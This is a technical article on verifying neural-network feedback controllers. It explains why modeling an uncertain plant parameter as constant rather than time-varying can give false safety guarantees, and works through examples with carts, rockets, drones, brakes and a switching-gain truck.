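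*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) verifies a neural controller for a pendulum with an uncertain actuator. The torque error can change at every moment but cannot exceed a fixed fraction α of the commanded torque. The paper notes that the proof also covers every constant gain between 1 − α and 1 + α. The paper does not show how much larger an error the controller could tolerate if the gain were known to be constant.

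The hand calculations for the unknown-gain loop, the pushed mass and the oscillator compare the models on ReLU controllers that compute simple linear commands. A larger ReLU network is also linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so the formula for an unknown push applies exactly to runs without switching. For other runs, an engineer can use the first-order estimate or simulations.

Plain random simulation can badly underestimate the set reachable under time-varying disturbances. If the pushed mass with ζ = 0.1 receives a new random push between −1 and 1 every 0.05 time units, successive pushes mostly cancel, and late in the run the displacement has a standard deviation of only about 0.2. In a thousand runs, it would rarely exceed 0.8 at any chosen moment. Constant pushes drawn from the same range produce displacements of up to 1 late in the run. The simulation would therefore make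 the varying set look smaller than the constant one, although the varying set extends to 6.39.

Lew and Pavone add to their sampling method a step that deliberately searches for bad disturbance sequences. After a first batch of random runs, the algorithm calculates how to change each run's starting state, parameters and disturbances to move its states further from the center of the sampled set. It shifts these inputs in that direction, resets any value outside its allowed range to the nearest allowed one, and simulates again. In their tests on a simple linear system, one such step covered considerably more of the true set than random sampling alone.

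To compare the models, the engineer can run this search once with a single parameter value for the whole run and once with a separate value for every step. For a linear loop and a single output at a single time, the effect of each push is proportional to the matching value of g, so a large enough shift takes each push to the correct end of its range and finds the worst sequence exactly. With a neural network in the loop, the search may stop at a sequence that is not the worst. If it finds a varying sequence that violates the safety limit, any proof of safety must use the fact that the parameter is constant.

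## Guarantees without a time limit

A reachable set covers only the steps that a tool has computed, so an analysis of 100 steps doesn't show whether the machine is safe at step 101. An *invariant set* removes this limit. It is a set S of states that the loop cannot leave, so if the current state is in S, the next one is too. If S contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the machine stays safe forever. Proving that S is invariant only requires checking one step from the states in S.

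With an uncertain parameter, the condition becomes

f(x, θ) ∈ S for every x ∈ S and every θ ∈ Θ

This condition does not depend on earlier values of θ, so the state stays in S even if θ changes at every step. S therefore contains the varying-parameter set V(k) for every k. An engineer who assumes θ is constant and checks each possible value with the same S is checking the same condition, so the proof also covers a varying θ.

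To benefit from a constant parameter, the engineer needs a separate set S(θ) for each value, such that f(x, θ) is in S(θ) whenever x is. If the parameter jumps from θ₁ to θ₂, the state is still in S(θ₁) but may lie outside S(θ₂), so the guarantee no longer holds.

Designers who have not yet fixed the controller look for a *controlled invariant set*, in which every state has at least one command that keeps the next state in the set. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates the largest such set from inside and outside for plants whose model includes a neural network. These plants have no uncertain parameter. If they had a parameter θ that the controller could not measure, the command chosen at each state would have to work for every value of θ, and the resulting set would again cover a varying θ.

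### Functions that decrease at every step

An invariant set guarantees that the state stays within bounds, but not that it converges to a target. A *Lyapunov function* can prove both. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and lower after every step. The usual symbol is V, but this section uses L(x) to avoid confusion with the sets V(k). All states with L(x) below a given level form an invariant set, and if L shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per step, the state converges to the target.

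For the unknown-gain loop, L(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function. The next state is (1 − b)·x, so L falls to at most a quarter of its value at every step for any gain b in [0.5, 1.5]. Since L does not depend on b, this holds even if the gain changes at every step.

The additive model of the same loop cannot prove convergence, because its reachable interval stays at [−0.5, 0.5]. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) shows how to find a final region like this for a neural loop with bounded disturbances. The method moves the corners of an initial invariant box forward in time, which gives a sequence of smaller invariant boxes.

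A Lyapunov function may also depend on the parameter. If L(x, θ) falls at every step for each fixed θ, the loop converges for every constant θ. This does not prove convergence when θ varies, because changing θ can raise L even when the state does not change.

### A loop that is stable only if its parameter is constant

With a single state, as in the unknown-gain loop, the two models agree about stability. Two states are enough for them to disagree:

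x₁(k+1) = 1.9·λ·x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = 1.9·(1 − λ)·x₁(k)

with λ in [0, 1]. In matrix form, x(k+1) = A(λ)·x(k) with A(λ) = [[0, 1.9λ], [1.9(1−λ), 0]]. This can be a neural feedback loop. Four ReLU neurons compute the commands 1.9·x₂ and 1.9·x₁, and two actuators share a power supply, so that the first delivers the fraction λ of its command and the second the fraction 1 − λ.

If λ is constant, two steps multiply both states by 3.61·λ(1 − λ). This factor is largest at λ = 0.5, where it is 0.9025. The *spectral radius* of A(λ), its long-run growth factor per step, is therefore at most 0.95, so the loop is stable for every constant λ.

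If λ alternates between 0 and 1, a step with λ = 0 takes the state from (1, 0) to (0, 1.9), and a step with λ = 1 then takes it to (3.61, 0). Each further pair of steps multiplies the first component by 3.61, so after ten steps it is about 613. With a constant λ, it would be at most 0.6.

Therefore, no continuous L(x) can fall at every step for every λ. Such a function would also fall along the alternating run. If that run starts at (ε, 0), where ε is 1 divided by a high power of 3.61, it later passes through (1, 0), so L(1, 0) would have to be smaller than L(ε, 0). But L(ε, 0) approaches zero as ε does, so L(1, 0) could not be positive.

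A parameter-dependent function does exist. One choice is the squared length of the current state plus that of the next state:

L(x, λ) = (1 + 3.61(1 − λ)²)·x₁² + (1 + 3.61λ²)·x₂²

For any constant λ, this falls at each step by at least 0.185 times the squared length of the state. In the alternating run, each step lowers L, but each switch raises it by much more:

| Event | State | λ | L(x, λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
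| Start | (1, 0) | 0 | 4.61 |
| First step | (0, 1.9) | 0 | 3.61 |
| λ switches | (0, 1.9) | 1 | 16.6 |
| Second step | (3.61, 0) | 1 | 13.0 |
| λ switches back | (3.61, 0) | 0 | 60.1 |

The loop tolerates an error of ±0.5 in a constant λ but only about ±0.026 in a varying one. The worst alternation between the ends of the range multiplies the first state by 3.61·λmax·(1 − λmin) every two steps. For a range centered on 0.5, this factor stays below 1 only if λ lies between about 0.474 and 0.526. Within those limits, x₁² + x₂² falls at every step.

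Even when the function does not depend on λ, a proof covers a varying λ only if the check allows every parameter value at every step. For example, x₁² + x₂² falls over every two steps for any constant λ from 0 to 1, because two steps multiply both states by at most 0.9025. This function depends only on the state, but a check that uses the same λ in both steps proves the decrease only for constant λ.

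### Common and parameter-dependent functions in robust control

Engineers studied this distinction long before neural controllers. They call a linear loop *quadratically stable* if a single function L(x) = xᵀPx decreases for every allowed parameter value. A parameter-dependent function uses a matrix P(θ) instead of a fixed P.

If a linear loop is stable for every constant value of its parameter, a suitable P(θ) always exists, because every stable matrix has a suitable P of its own. If there is only one parameter, P(θ) can be a polynomial in θ whose degree has a known upper limit. In the example above, degree 2 was enough. For a varying parameter, a common P is sufficient for stability but not necessary, because some loops are stable under every variation but have only non-quadratic common Lyapunov functions.

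A common P is much easier to check. If the next state depends linearly on θ, then xᵀPx after the step is a convex function of θ, so its maximum lies at an end of the parameter range and only the ends need checking. Both ends must be checked with the same P, because stability at each end does not guarantee stability between them. With 2.1 in place of 1.9, A(0) and A(1) would still bring any state to zero in two steps, but at λ = 0.5 the state would grow by 5 percent per step.

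Because of this convenience, designers often use a common function even when they assume a constant parameter. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) gives an example from model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly optimizes a plan for the next few steps. For plants with unknown parameters, most existing methods assume that one linear feedback gain stabilizes every possible plant with a common quadratic function. Dey and Bhasin call this assumption restrictive and instead use a gain and a matrix P that depend on the current parameter estimate. However, they treat the remaining model error as an additive disturbance, which reintroduces part of the conservatism.

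Parameter-dependent functions can also cover parameters with a limited rate of change, because a small change in θ raises L only a little. *Affine Parameter-Dependent Lyapunov Functions for LPV Systems with Affine Dependence* (Cox, Weiland and Tóth, 2018) treats this case.

### Constraints on the uncertain component

Integral quadratic constraints, which gave the two bounds for the Van der Pol oscillator, make the same distinction in another form. For an unknown number δ of size at most r, the uncertain component turns a signal v into w = δ·v. The simplest constraint on it is

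Σ ( r²·v(k)² − w(k)² ) ≥ 0

Every term of the sum is nonnegative whatever value δ has at that step, so a proof that uses only this inequality also holds when δ varies.

A constant δ satisfies more inequalities. It *commutes* with every linear filter F, which means that filtering v and then multiplying by δ gives the same result as multiplying first. The inequality therefore still holds after both signals pass through F:

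Σ ( r²·(Fv)(k)² − (Fw)(k)² ) ≥ 0

Suppose F subtracts the previous value of a signal from the current one, and v stays at 1. After the first step, Fv is zero, and Fw is also zero if δ is constant. If δ instead alternates between r and −r, Fw has size 2r at each of those steps, and the inequality fails. Including the inequality in the proof therefore excludes this alternating δ.

*An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) uses this commuting property for any linear component that does not change over time, so the filtered inequality covers those components too. For varying real parameters, *Finite Horizon Robustness Analysis of LTV Systems Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2017) suggests a different refinement, letting the weights in the inequality change during the run.

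Labeling a parameter constant rather than time-varying has no effect unless the inequalities for the two cases differ. *A μ-Analysis and Synthesis Framework for Partial Integral Equations using IQCs* (2025) lists constant and time-varying real parameters as separate cases but uses constraints of the same form for both. Its proofs are sound for a constant parameter, but they do not use the fact that it is constant.

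Extra constraints can make a large difference. *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Megretski and Rantzer, 1995) analyzes a loop with feedback gain k and a saturating actuator. A constraint without a filter proves stability for k below 8.12. It requires only that the actuator's output stay between zero and the full command, so the proof also covers an effective gain that varies freely between 0 and k. A second constraint, which uses the fact that the saturation curve is fixed, raises the limit to 8.90. A third also uses the curve's shape and proves stability for every positive k. A short calculation shows that the loop without saturation is stable for every constant positive gain, so the limit of 8.12 came from the constraint.

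Megretski and Rantzer also explain that if no weighted combination of the constraints proves stability, then some component that satisfies all of them destabilizes the loop. That component may be one that the real machine cannot contain, such as an actuator whose gain alternates when the real actuator's gain is constant.

### Certificates for neural loops

A *certificate* is the function or set on which such a proof relies. For a neural loop, it must account for both the network and the uncertain plant. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) treat each neuron as an uncertain component whose output lies in a *sector*, the region between two straight lines through the origin. For a ReLU with input v, these lines are 0 and v.

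Used alone, the sector constraint treats a fixed, known neuron as one whose gain may change at every step. In the unknown-gain loop, it allows each of the two neurons to output anything from 0 to 1 times its input, so the command can be anything from 0 to −2x. Even with a perfect actuator, the next state could be anywhere from −x to x, so no Lyapunov function is guaranteed to decrease. The method works better with smooth neurons over a small range. For example, tanh has a gain between 0.997 and 1 for inputs within ±0.1.

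Yin and colleagues can add a constraint that connects a neuron's inputs and outputs at successive steps, which is possible because the neuron computes the same function each time. They test it on a car that steers along a lane at 28 meters per second. The determinant that measures the certified region rises from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. (The paper calls this determinant proportional to the volume, but the volume grows with its square root, so the region becomes about 1.9 times as large.)

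The first theorem assumes an exactly known linear plant and uses one function xᵀPx. The second adds an uncertain component and covers every component that satisfies the chosen constraints. In the car example, the steering error comes from a linear component that does not change over time and has a gain of at most 0.1. A plain bound on its gain would also cover an error that varies arbitrarily within 10 percent of the command. With a filtered constraint, the function also depends on the filter's internal state, and the guarantee covers only components that satisfy the filtered inequality.

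Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, deliberately choose the broader model. They train a controller for high reward and, whenever it fails a stability test, replace it with a nearby controller that passes. The test concerns the *disk margin*, which classically covers actuator errors that change the gain and timing of the command in a fixed way. They extend it to errors that vary over time, and their unfiltered constraint covers exactly this larger class. One setting of the margin allows any actuator gain between 0.5 and 1.5, the range in the unknown-gain loop, and lets the gain change at every moment. Junnarkar and colleagues point out that adding filters would restrict the proof to errors that do not vary.

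*Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) assumes a linear plant whose matrix entries each lie in a known interval. It defines the *region of attraction* as the set of starting states from which the loop converges to its target when the matrices are unknown but fixed. The proof finds a single function xᵀPx that decreases at every step for every allowed matrix. It therefore also covers matrices that change from step to step, although the theorem is stated only for fixed ones. This matters for one of the paper's motivating examples, car tire wear, because a tire's properties change as it wears.

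The intervals add a second source of conservatism. In one example, a pendulum's length is known to within 1 centimeter, and the same length affects three matrix entries. An interval matrix treats these entries as independent, so the proof also covers matrices whose entries correspond to three different lengths. On the full range of λ, intervals around the entries of A(λ) would include a matrix with 1.9 in both places, which gives a loop that grows by a factor of 1.9 per step although its matrix is constant.

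In return, the test is fast when it uses a simplified condition, which took Zhang and Xu less than a second each for chains of three and four carts connected by springs. Checking all corners of the intervals took 673 seconds for three carts and more than three hours for four. For three carts, the region certified by the simplified condition was less than 1 percent smaller than the one found by checking all corners.

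An invariant region can also be a polytope, which has flat faces, instead of an ellipsoid. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, train networks together with an invariant polytope. No allowed disturbance may make the velocity point outward anywhere on its faces. This condition involves only the current state and disturbance, so the polytope remains invariant however the disturbance changes over time, as their definition of invariance requires.

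One of their illustrations is a cart with position x₁ and velocity x₂, controlled by the force −2x₁ − 3x₂, which two ReLU neurons can compute. No box can be invariant, since a cart at the largest position with a positive velocity leaves the box at once. Limiting x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ each to [−1, 1] cuts off the corners where this happens and gives an invariant polytope. If the actuator delivers b times the force, the state on every face still moves inward or along the face for any b of at least 1/3. The same polytope therefore proves that the position stays within ±1 forever for any b between 0.5 and 1.5, whether b is constant or varies over time.

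In a larger example, Harapanahalli and Coogan allow an error of ±2 percent in each of 11 coefficients of a segway's equations. These coefficients would normally stay constant during a ride, but the method treats them as independent disturbances. In another example, each of up to 28 vehicles has an actuator gain that may vary by 10 percent. Both the assumption and the proof use the varying-parameter model. The paper does not report how much larger the errors could be if they were constant.

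For the segway, the paper compares its method with FI-ODE, which first trains the network and then verifies that a level set of a Lyapunov function is invariant by checking samples along its boundary. FI-ODE took 2,758 seconds, compared with 150 for the paper's method, but certified a region about 100 times as large. FI-ODE certifies one region for all the allowed errors, so its guarantee also covers errors that change over time.

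A neural network can serve as the Lyapunov function or as a *barrier function*, which is positive on a set of safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, and whose change along each run must keep it from crossing zero. Training usually penalizes violations at random pairs of a state and a parameter value. If the network takes only the state as input and a verifier proves the one-step condition for all pairs, the certificate covers a varying parameter, even if each simulation used to collect the training states kept θ constant. If the network also takes θ as input, a proof for each fixed value covers only constant parameters. Such a network can succeed on loops such as A(λ), where no function of the state alone can, but the verifier has to cover the parameter range as an extra dimension. A low training loss establishes neither guarantee, because the condition may fail between the sampled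 pairs.

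## When a fixed parameter gives a false guarantee

For the cart in the unknown-gain loop, an engineer can use the constant-parameter model to prove that x(2) stays above −0.1. But if the gain is 0.5 in the first step and 1.5 in the second, the cart ends at −0.25, past the wall. Both gains lie in the range that the proof covers. The proof is correct, but it applies only to actuators whose gain stays constant, and this actuator's gain changes between steps.

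Tests at constant gains do not reveal the problem either. An engineer could run the cart a thousand times, each time with a different constant gain between 0.5 and 1.5, and never see a negative x(2), because x(2) goes negative only if the gain changes during a run.

Some proofs still hold when the parameter varies over time. For example, the bounds on each coordinate remain valid in a monotone loop, but the engineer must first prove that the loop is monotone.

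### Quantities that change during the run

Burning fuel can change a vehicle's mass quickly. According to *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, the Saturn V rocket weighed about 6.2 million pounds at liftoff, and its first stage burned 4.58 million pounds of propellant in 150 seconds. NASA's *Saturn Apollo Program* gives the rate as over 15 tons per second. Just before the rocket dropped the empty stage, it weighed about a quarter of what it had at liftoff, so the same thrust produced almost four times the acceleration.

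The range from 1.6 to 6.2 million pounds contains every mass the rocket had during those 150 seconds, but no constant mass in it reproduces the flight. With constant mass and thrust, a rocket that starts from rest covers a distance of exactly half its final speed times the elapsed time. A rocket that burns fuel gains more of its speed late, so it covers less than this constant-mass distance. With the Saturn V's figures, steady thrust, and no gravity or air drag, it covers 22 percent less. An engineer could therefore prove for every constant mass in the range that the rocket covers at least 90 percent of the constant-mass distance, but the claim would be false for the rocket that burns fuel.

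Cargo can also shift. After a Boeing 747 freighter crashed at Bagram in Afghanistan, US investigators at the NTSB (2015) found strong evidence that a military vehicle in the hold moved backward into the tail during takeoff. It damaged hydraulic systems and parts of the horizontal stabilizer, and the crew could not regain control of the plane's pitch. A model that treats the center of mass as an unknown constant within a range accounts for uncertain loading but not for this shift. Even a model with a time-varying center of mass would omit the damage to the controls.

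A car's tires can lose half their grip in a moment when it drives onto a wet or icy patch. UN Regulation 13-H requires tests of anti-lock brakes on two uniform surfaces, one with a coefficient of adhesion of about 0.8 and one with at most 0.3. It also requires full braking while the car passes from a surface with a coefficient of at least 0.5 to one with at most half as much grip. The wheels must not lock, except briefly. When the car passes from low grip to high grip, it must brake harder within a reasonable time and hold its course.

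The tests on uniform surfaces cannot replace the test with a transition, because the brake pressure settles on the first surface at a level that the second cannot support, and the controller has to reduce it before the wheels lock. A constant-friction analysis that starts with the brakes off may never include that combination of high pressure and low grip. Another test puts the left and right wheels on different surfaces, which a single friction coefficient cannot represent even if nothing changes over time.

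Battery-powered machines lose actuator strength as they run. *L1Quad* (2023) reports that the voltage of each cell in a quadrotor's battery falls from 4.2 to 3.2 volts, and that thrust at a fixed motor command is proportional to the square of the voltage. The same command therefore produces about 42 percent less thrust at the lower voltage. In a test with a 0.5-kilogram payload, the quadrotor held its height of 1 meter with an adaptive controller but sank without one. This loss of thrust can take only minutes. The small Crazyflie drone in *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) flies for about seven minutes and becomes uncontrollable at low voltage.

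A drone's battery voltage may not be practically constant, even over a horizon of one second. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren, 2026) models a 38-gram drone with a neural controller. By its figures, gradual discharge at full power lowers the voltage by about 0.17 volts per minute. The voltage also sags under load. After a sudden jump from idle to full power, one of the model's several sag terms alone lowers it within a few tenths of a second by almost as much as a minute of discharge does. The drone's software raises the motor commands to compensate, but it relies on a voltage smoothed over about 0.2 seconds, so it reacts late to a fast drop. The actuator gain can therefore change within a single maneuver.

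Actuators usually wear slowly. One that weakens over months has practically the same gain throughout a ten-second run, so a constant parameter may be adequate, provided its range still contains the worn actuator's gain.

### Gains that depend on the state

The effective gain can also vary when the machine itself does not change. Suppose the cart's actuator delivers 1.5 times the commanded move, up to a maximum distance of 0.6. From x = 1, the network commands a move of −1 and the actuator delivers −0.6, an effective gain of 0.6. From x = 0.4, the network commands −0.4 and the actuator again delivers −0.6, an effective gain of 1.5. The cart ends at −0.2, past the wall at −0.1.

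For every position between −1 and 1, this actuator's effective gain lies between 0.6 and 1.5, inside the verified range. An engineer who measured the gain repeatedly with the same command would get the same value every time and might conclude that the constant model is justified.

Friction causes the same difficulty because it depends on how fast two surfaces slide over each other. Regulation 13-H describes tire grip as a curve over wheel slip and gives its peak separately from its value when the wheel is locked. Even on a uniform road, the friction coefficient therefore changes as the brakes slow the wheel. The drone's battery voltage also changes during operation, because the network's commands determine how far it sags.

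### Model errors, wind and sensor noise

Engineers often replace a plant's equations with simpler ones by linearizing them, by dropping less important states (*model reduction*), or by training a network to imitate the plant. Each method leaves an error that depends on the state. After model reduction, the error can also depend on the plant's earlier motion, because that motion affects the current values of the dropped states.

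For example, a learned model of the cart with a gain of 1.4 might be x(k+1) = −0.4·x(k), with an error of at most 0.03 in magnitude. If the engineer models the error as an unknown constant, the analysis proves that the cart eventually stays within about 0.021 of its target. But the real error could be a fixed function of the state, equal to −0.03 whenever x is positive and +0.03 whenever x is negative. The cart then changes sides at every step, so the error changes sign too, and the cart ends up jumping between 0.05 and −0.05, which is the worst case of the time-varying model.

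Ye and colleagues handle linearization errors soundly. For each small box of states and commands, they bound the error and allow any error up to that bound, which shrinks with the square of the box's width. They treat the learned part of the model as exact and leave its deviation from the real plant to future work. In their lane-keeping example, the network's mean squared error corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0007 per step. This is an average over test data, so the error at some states may be much larger.

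One term in a model may stand for several physical effects, and it can vary even if their causes are constant. For example, a battery mounted slightly off center causes a turning moment equal to its fixed offset times the thrust, so the moment varies as the thrust changes throughout the flight. *End-to-end Neural Network Based Quadcopter control* (2023) found that turning moments missing from the model contributed significantly to the gap between simulation and real flight. The drone therefore estimates these moments on board and feeds the estimate to its network.

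Wind changes by itself, so an analysis that assumes constant wind can be badly wrong for a machine that oscillates. For the pushed mass with a damping ratio of 0.1, assuming a constant push could lead an engineer to conclude that the mass never reaches a wall at distance 2, but gusts of the same strength can push it more than three times that far.

Sensor noise acts through the controller. If the cart's gain is exactly 1 and the network receives the position with an error n(k), the next position is −n(k). A constant error of 0.1 leaves the cart at rest 0.1 from its target. An error that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 makes the cart jump by 0.2 at every step, so a proof that the cart comes to rest under a constant error does not hold for time-varying noise of the same size.

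### A truck whose controller gains switch

The truck of Althoff and colleagues, for which varying parameters gave the tighter sets, is also a machine that constant parameters cannot represent. Its controller steers toward a desired yaw rate, which is how fast the truck turns about its vertical axis. The controller multiplies the current error by a gain k₁ and the accumulated error by a gain k₂. Both depend on speed:

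| Speed (m/s) | k₁ | k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 to 30 | 0.5 | 2 |
| above 30 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The truck brakes at 0.7 g, slowing from about 33 to 10 meters per second in about 3.4 seconds. Meanwhile it may swerve, with a desired sideways acceleration of up to 0.4 g in either direction. The task is to prove that it does not roll over. No constant pair of gains describes this run, because the truck's speed passes through all three rows of the table. The speed measurement may also be off by up to 0.5 meters per second, so the exact times when the gains switch are unknown.

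The standard method treats the truck as a *hybrid system*, with a separate set of equations for each speed range. Each time the reachable set intersects a switching region, the method has to enclose the result in new zonotopes, which noticeably widens the computed range of the accumulated error.

Althoff and colleagues replace the switches with varying parameters, which they call *continuization*. Every 0.01 seconds, the program checks which speeds the truck may have. If they all belong to one row of the table, it uses that row's gains. If the controller could be using either of two rows, the program lets the gains vary over a range that covers both, such as 0.5 to 0.6 for k₁ and 2 to 2.5 for k₂. It can then apply the Peano-Baker method for varying matrices without computing any intersection. The truck's equations also contain the speed v, 1/v and 1/v², so the program treats these as varying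 parameters too and updates their ranges at each step.

This run gave much tighter sets in four states, which describe the truck's rolling motion. It could therefore prove in 38 seconds what the hybrid method could not prove in 85 seconds.

The replacement loses little precision here because the gains are rarely uncertain. The starting speed is known to within 0.5 meters per second, so at 0.7 g the whole range of speeds crosses a switching band in about 0.15 seconds. The gains on the two sides of the band differ by only a fifth to a third. Althoff and colleagues recommend the method when intersections cause most of the error and the larger parameter range has little effect. The method also requires that the truck's state not jump at a switch.

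The sector constraint for ReLU neurons uses the same idea, but its range of gains is much wider than the truck's and applies throughout the run.

### Sound models that allow less variation

If treating a parameter as constant is unsound, the engineer can often build the model around another quantity that is constant, instead of letting the parameter take any value at any moment.

Suppose the largest possible move, c, of the earlier cart with the limited actuator is an unknown constant between 0.5 and 0.6. The first move takes the cart from 1 to 1 − c. The second move also reaches the limit for these values of c, so x(2) = 1 − 2c, which lies between −0.2 and 0. Assuming a constant gain between 0.5 and 1.5 gives the range [0, 0.25] for x(2), which misses almost all of these positions. Letting the gain vary gives [−0.25, 0.25], which is sound but two and a half times as wide as necessary.

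A rocket's mass changes during flight, but its starting mass and burn rate may be nearly constant. If the engineer knows both to within 1 percent for the Saturn V, the mass after 75 seconds is known to within about 2.2 percent. The unrestricted varying model would allow the mass to jump by a factor of almost four at any moment.

For the drone, one can add the battery's internal states to the plant, so that the voltage follows from the earlier motor commands. On flights not used for fitting, the model by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues predicted the voltage with a typical error of 32 millivolts. At high load, 95 percent of the errors were below about 84 millivolts. These errors are small compared with the one-volt difference between a charged and an empty cell. The analysis must still treat the remaining error as time-varying, and a proof needs a bound that also covers the other 5 percent of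 errors.

Knowing that a parameter can change only once, as when a payload slips and then stays where it is, can also tighten the bounds. For the undamped oscillator with k between 0.9 and 1.1, a single switch can increase the amplitude by at most 11 percent, far less than repeated switching can. In the unknown-gain loop, this knowledge does not tighten the lower bound on x(4), because a gain of 0.5 in the first step and 1.5 in the next three already gives −0.0625, the lowest value that any varying gain can produce.

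In the unknown-gain loop, x(2) falls below −0.1 only if the gain changes by more than 0.63 between the two steps, so a proven limit on the gain's rate of change can restore the guarantee.

Yin and colleagues limit the total energy of a disturbance on an aircraft's elevator, meaning the integral of its square over the run. The disturbance can therefore be strong briefly but not throughout. Their method can also use a limit on how quickly this energy accumulates, which makes the computed set smaller.

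### A test for each uncertain quantity

Before modeling an uncertain quantity as a constant, an engineer should check whether it can change within the horizon, whether it depends on the state or the command, and whether it stands for several effects. If none of these is true, the constant model is sound. Otherwise, the engineer needs either a reason why the quantity still stays constant or a different model.

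The horizon here is the whole time the guarantee must cover. If a tool analyzes one second of flight and the engineer reuses the result for every later second, a battery that discharges over minutes changes within the horizon.

When a quantity combines several effects, the engineer may know that one of them is constant and overlook the others. For example, "actuator gain" can include a fixed gear ratio, a falling voltage and a saturating motor. It is better to write such a quantity as a formula and apply the test to each part.

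| Quantity | Why it may vary | A sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of a firmly attached payload | it does not | unknown constant |
| Mass of a rocket | fuel burn | constant starting mass and burn rate, if both are steady |
| Thrust per motor command | discharge and sag under load | battery states plus a varying error |
| Tire grip | road surface and wheel slip | varying, with a separate value for each wheel |
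| Error of a learned model | different at each state | varying, with a bound for each region |
| Sensor error | noise on top of a fixed offset | constant offset plus varying noise |
| Wind | gusts | varying |

If the engineer cannot settle the answer, the varying model is the safe choice as long as its range is correct.

### Constant mass, varying wind

The test applies to each quantity separately, so one model can contain both kinds. In a *mixed model*, the loop becomes

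x(k+1) = f(x(k), θ, w(k))

where θ is constant and w(k) may change at every step, as for Lew and Pavone's quadrotor with an uncertain payload in severe wind.

Suppose the cart's gain is constant between 0.5 and 1.5, and wind moves the cart by up to 0.05 in either direction at each step. Then

x(2) = (1 − b)² + (1 − b)·w(0) + w(1)

which lies between about −0.051 and 0.325. The cart stays clear of the wall at −0.1. If the engineer lets the gain vary as well, simply because the wind does, the interval becomes [−0.325, 0.325] and the proof fails.

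A tool has to preserve this distinction throughout the computation. With polynomial zonotopes, for example, it has to keep the same numbered factor for θ at every step but create a new one for each w(k). If the engineer splits the range of θ into cells, the analysis of each cell must still cover the full range of w at every step.

In one of their aircraft examples, Yin and colleagues combine the elevator disturbance with an unknown distortion of the elevator command. The distortion may delay or smooth the command, but it does so in the same way throughout the run. They compute bounds for distortion gains of up to 0.1 and up to 0.4.

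## Slowly changing parameters and learning from measurements

An actuator that weakens as it warms up does not have a constant gain, but its gain cannot jump from one end of its range to the other between two steps either. Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019), in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, describe such a parameter by limiting its change per step:

θ(t+1) ∈ Θ ∩ (θ(t) ⊕ Ω)

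Here Ω is the set of possible changes in one step, and θ(t) ⊕ Ω contains every sum of θ(t) and a member of Ω. The next value must therefore lie near the current one and inside the overall range Θ. The parameter is constant if Ω contains only zero, and it varies freely within Θ if Ω is large enough for any value in Θ to follow any other.

### A rate limit in the unknown-gain loop

Suppose the cart's gain b can change by at most δ from one step to the next. Let a₀ = 1 − b(0) and a₁ = 1 − b(1), so x(2) = a₀·a₁. Both factors lie in [−0.5, 0.5] and differ by at most δ.

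The product is negative only if the factors have opposite signs. The distance between them is then |a₀| + |a₁|, so this sum is at most δ. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so |a₀|·|a₁| is at most (δ/2)². Therefore

x(2) ≥ −δ²/4

For δ up to 1, the cart reaches this bound when the gain is first 1 − δ/2 and then 1 + δ/2. The cart stays clear of the wall if δ is below about 0.63, the value at which δ²/4 equals 0.1.

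Because of the square, slow changes have very little effect in this loop. With δ = 0.1, the lower bound on x(2) is −0.0025, compared with −0.25 for a free gain. A similar calculation gives x(4) ≥ −δ⁴ for δ up to 0.19. With δ = 0.1, this bound is −0.0001, compared with −0.0625 for a free gain.

Other loops tolerate slow parameter changes less well. Suppose the stiffness in the undamped oscillator x″ = −k·x varies as k = 1 + 0.01·sin 2t. It never changes faster than 0.02 per time unit, but with the right timing the amplitude grows by about 1.6 percent per cycle, without limit. A damping ratio of about 0.0025 would stop this growth. A rate limit therefore protects a loop only if the loop also has some damping.

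### Computing with a rate limit

If the parameter can change at a limited rate, the update θ(k+1) = θ(k) in the augmented state becomes θ(k+1) = θ(k) + v(k), where the change v(k) is unknown but lies in Ω. In continuous time, θ̇ = 0 becomes θ̇ = v, with a bound on |v|. Here v is an additive disturbance that acts only on the extra coordinate θ. A tool can still compute each set of pairs (x, θ) from the previous one.

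The limit δ on how much the parameter can change from one step to the next helps only if the computation preserves the link between successive parameter values. Boxes lose this link, so if the gain can initially take any value in Θ, they are the same as for a freely varying gain, however small δ is.

With polynomials, 1 − b(0) is again α/2, and 1 − b(1) is α/2 + δβ, where β is a new factor between −1 and 1. This gives

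x(2) = α²/4 + (δ/2)·αβ

The smallest value of this expression is −δ²/4, which is the correct lower bound. A program that bounds the two terms separately gets −δ/2, so for δ = 0.2 it gives −0.1 instead of −0.01. Both methods give an upper bound of 0.35 instead of 0.25, because the formula lets the gain leave the range [0.5, 1.5]. Correcting this requires intersecting the set with Θ at each step, which is awkward for zonotopes.

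Dividing Θ into cells also works if the analysis accounts for the gain moving between them. With ten equal cells and δ = 0.1, the gain can stay in its cell or move to a neighboring one at each step. A tool that stores one box of states per cell, and propagates it only to the same cell and its neighbors, computes the interval [−0.01, 0.25] for x(2).

### Jumps and predicted changes

A rate limit is wrong for a parameter that jumps, as when a payload falls off or a part breaks, but the engineer can limit the number of jumps. With at most one jump, the analysis follows the constant model up to a possible jump time, pairs every state reached by then with every θ in Θ, and continues with the constant model. It repeats this for every possible jump time and takes the union of the resulting reachable sets.

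The loop A(λ) diverges when λ keeps alternating, but it still converges if λ jumps only a finite number of times, because λ is constant after the last jump.

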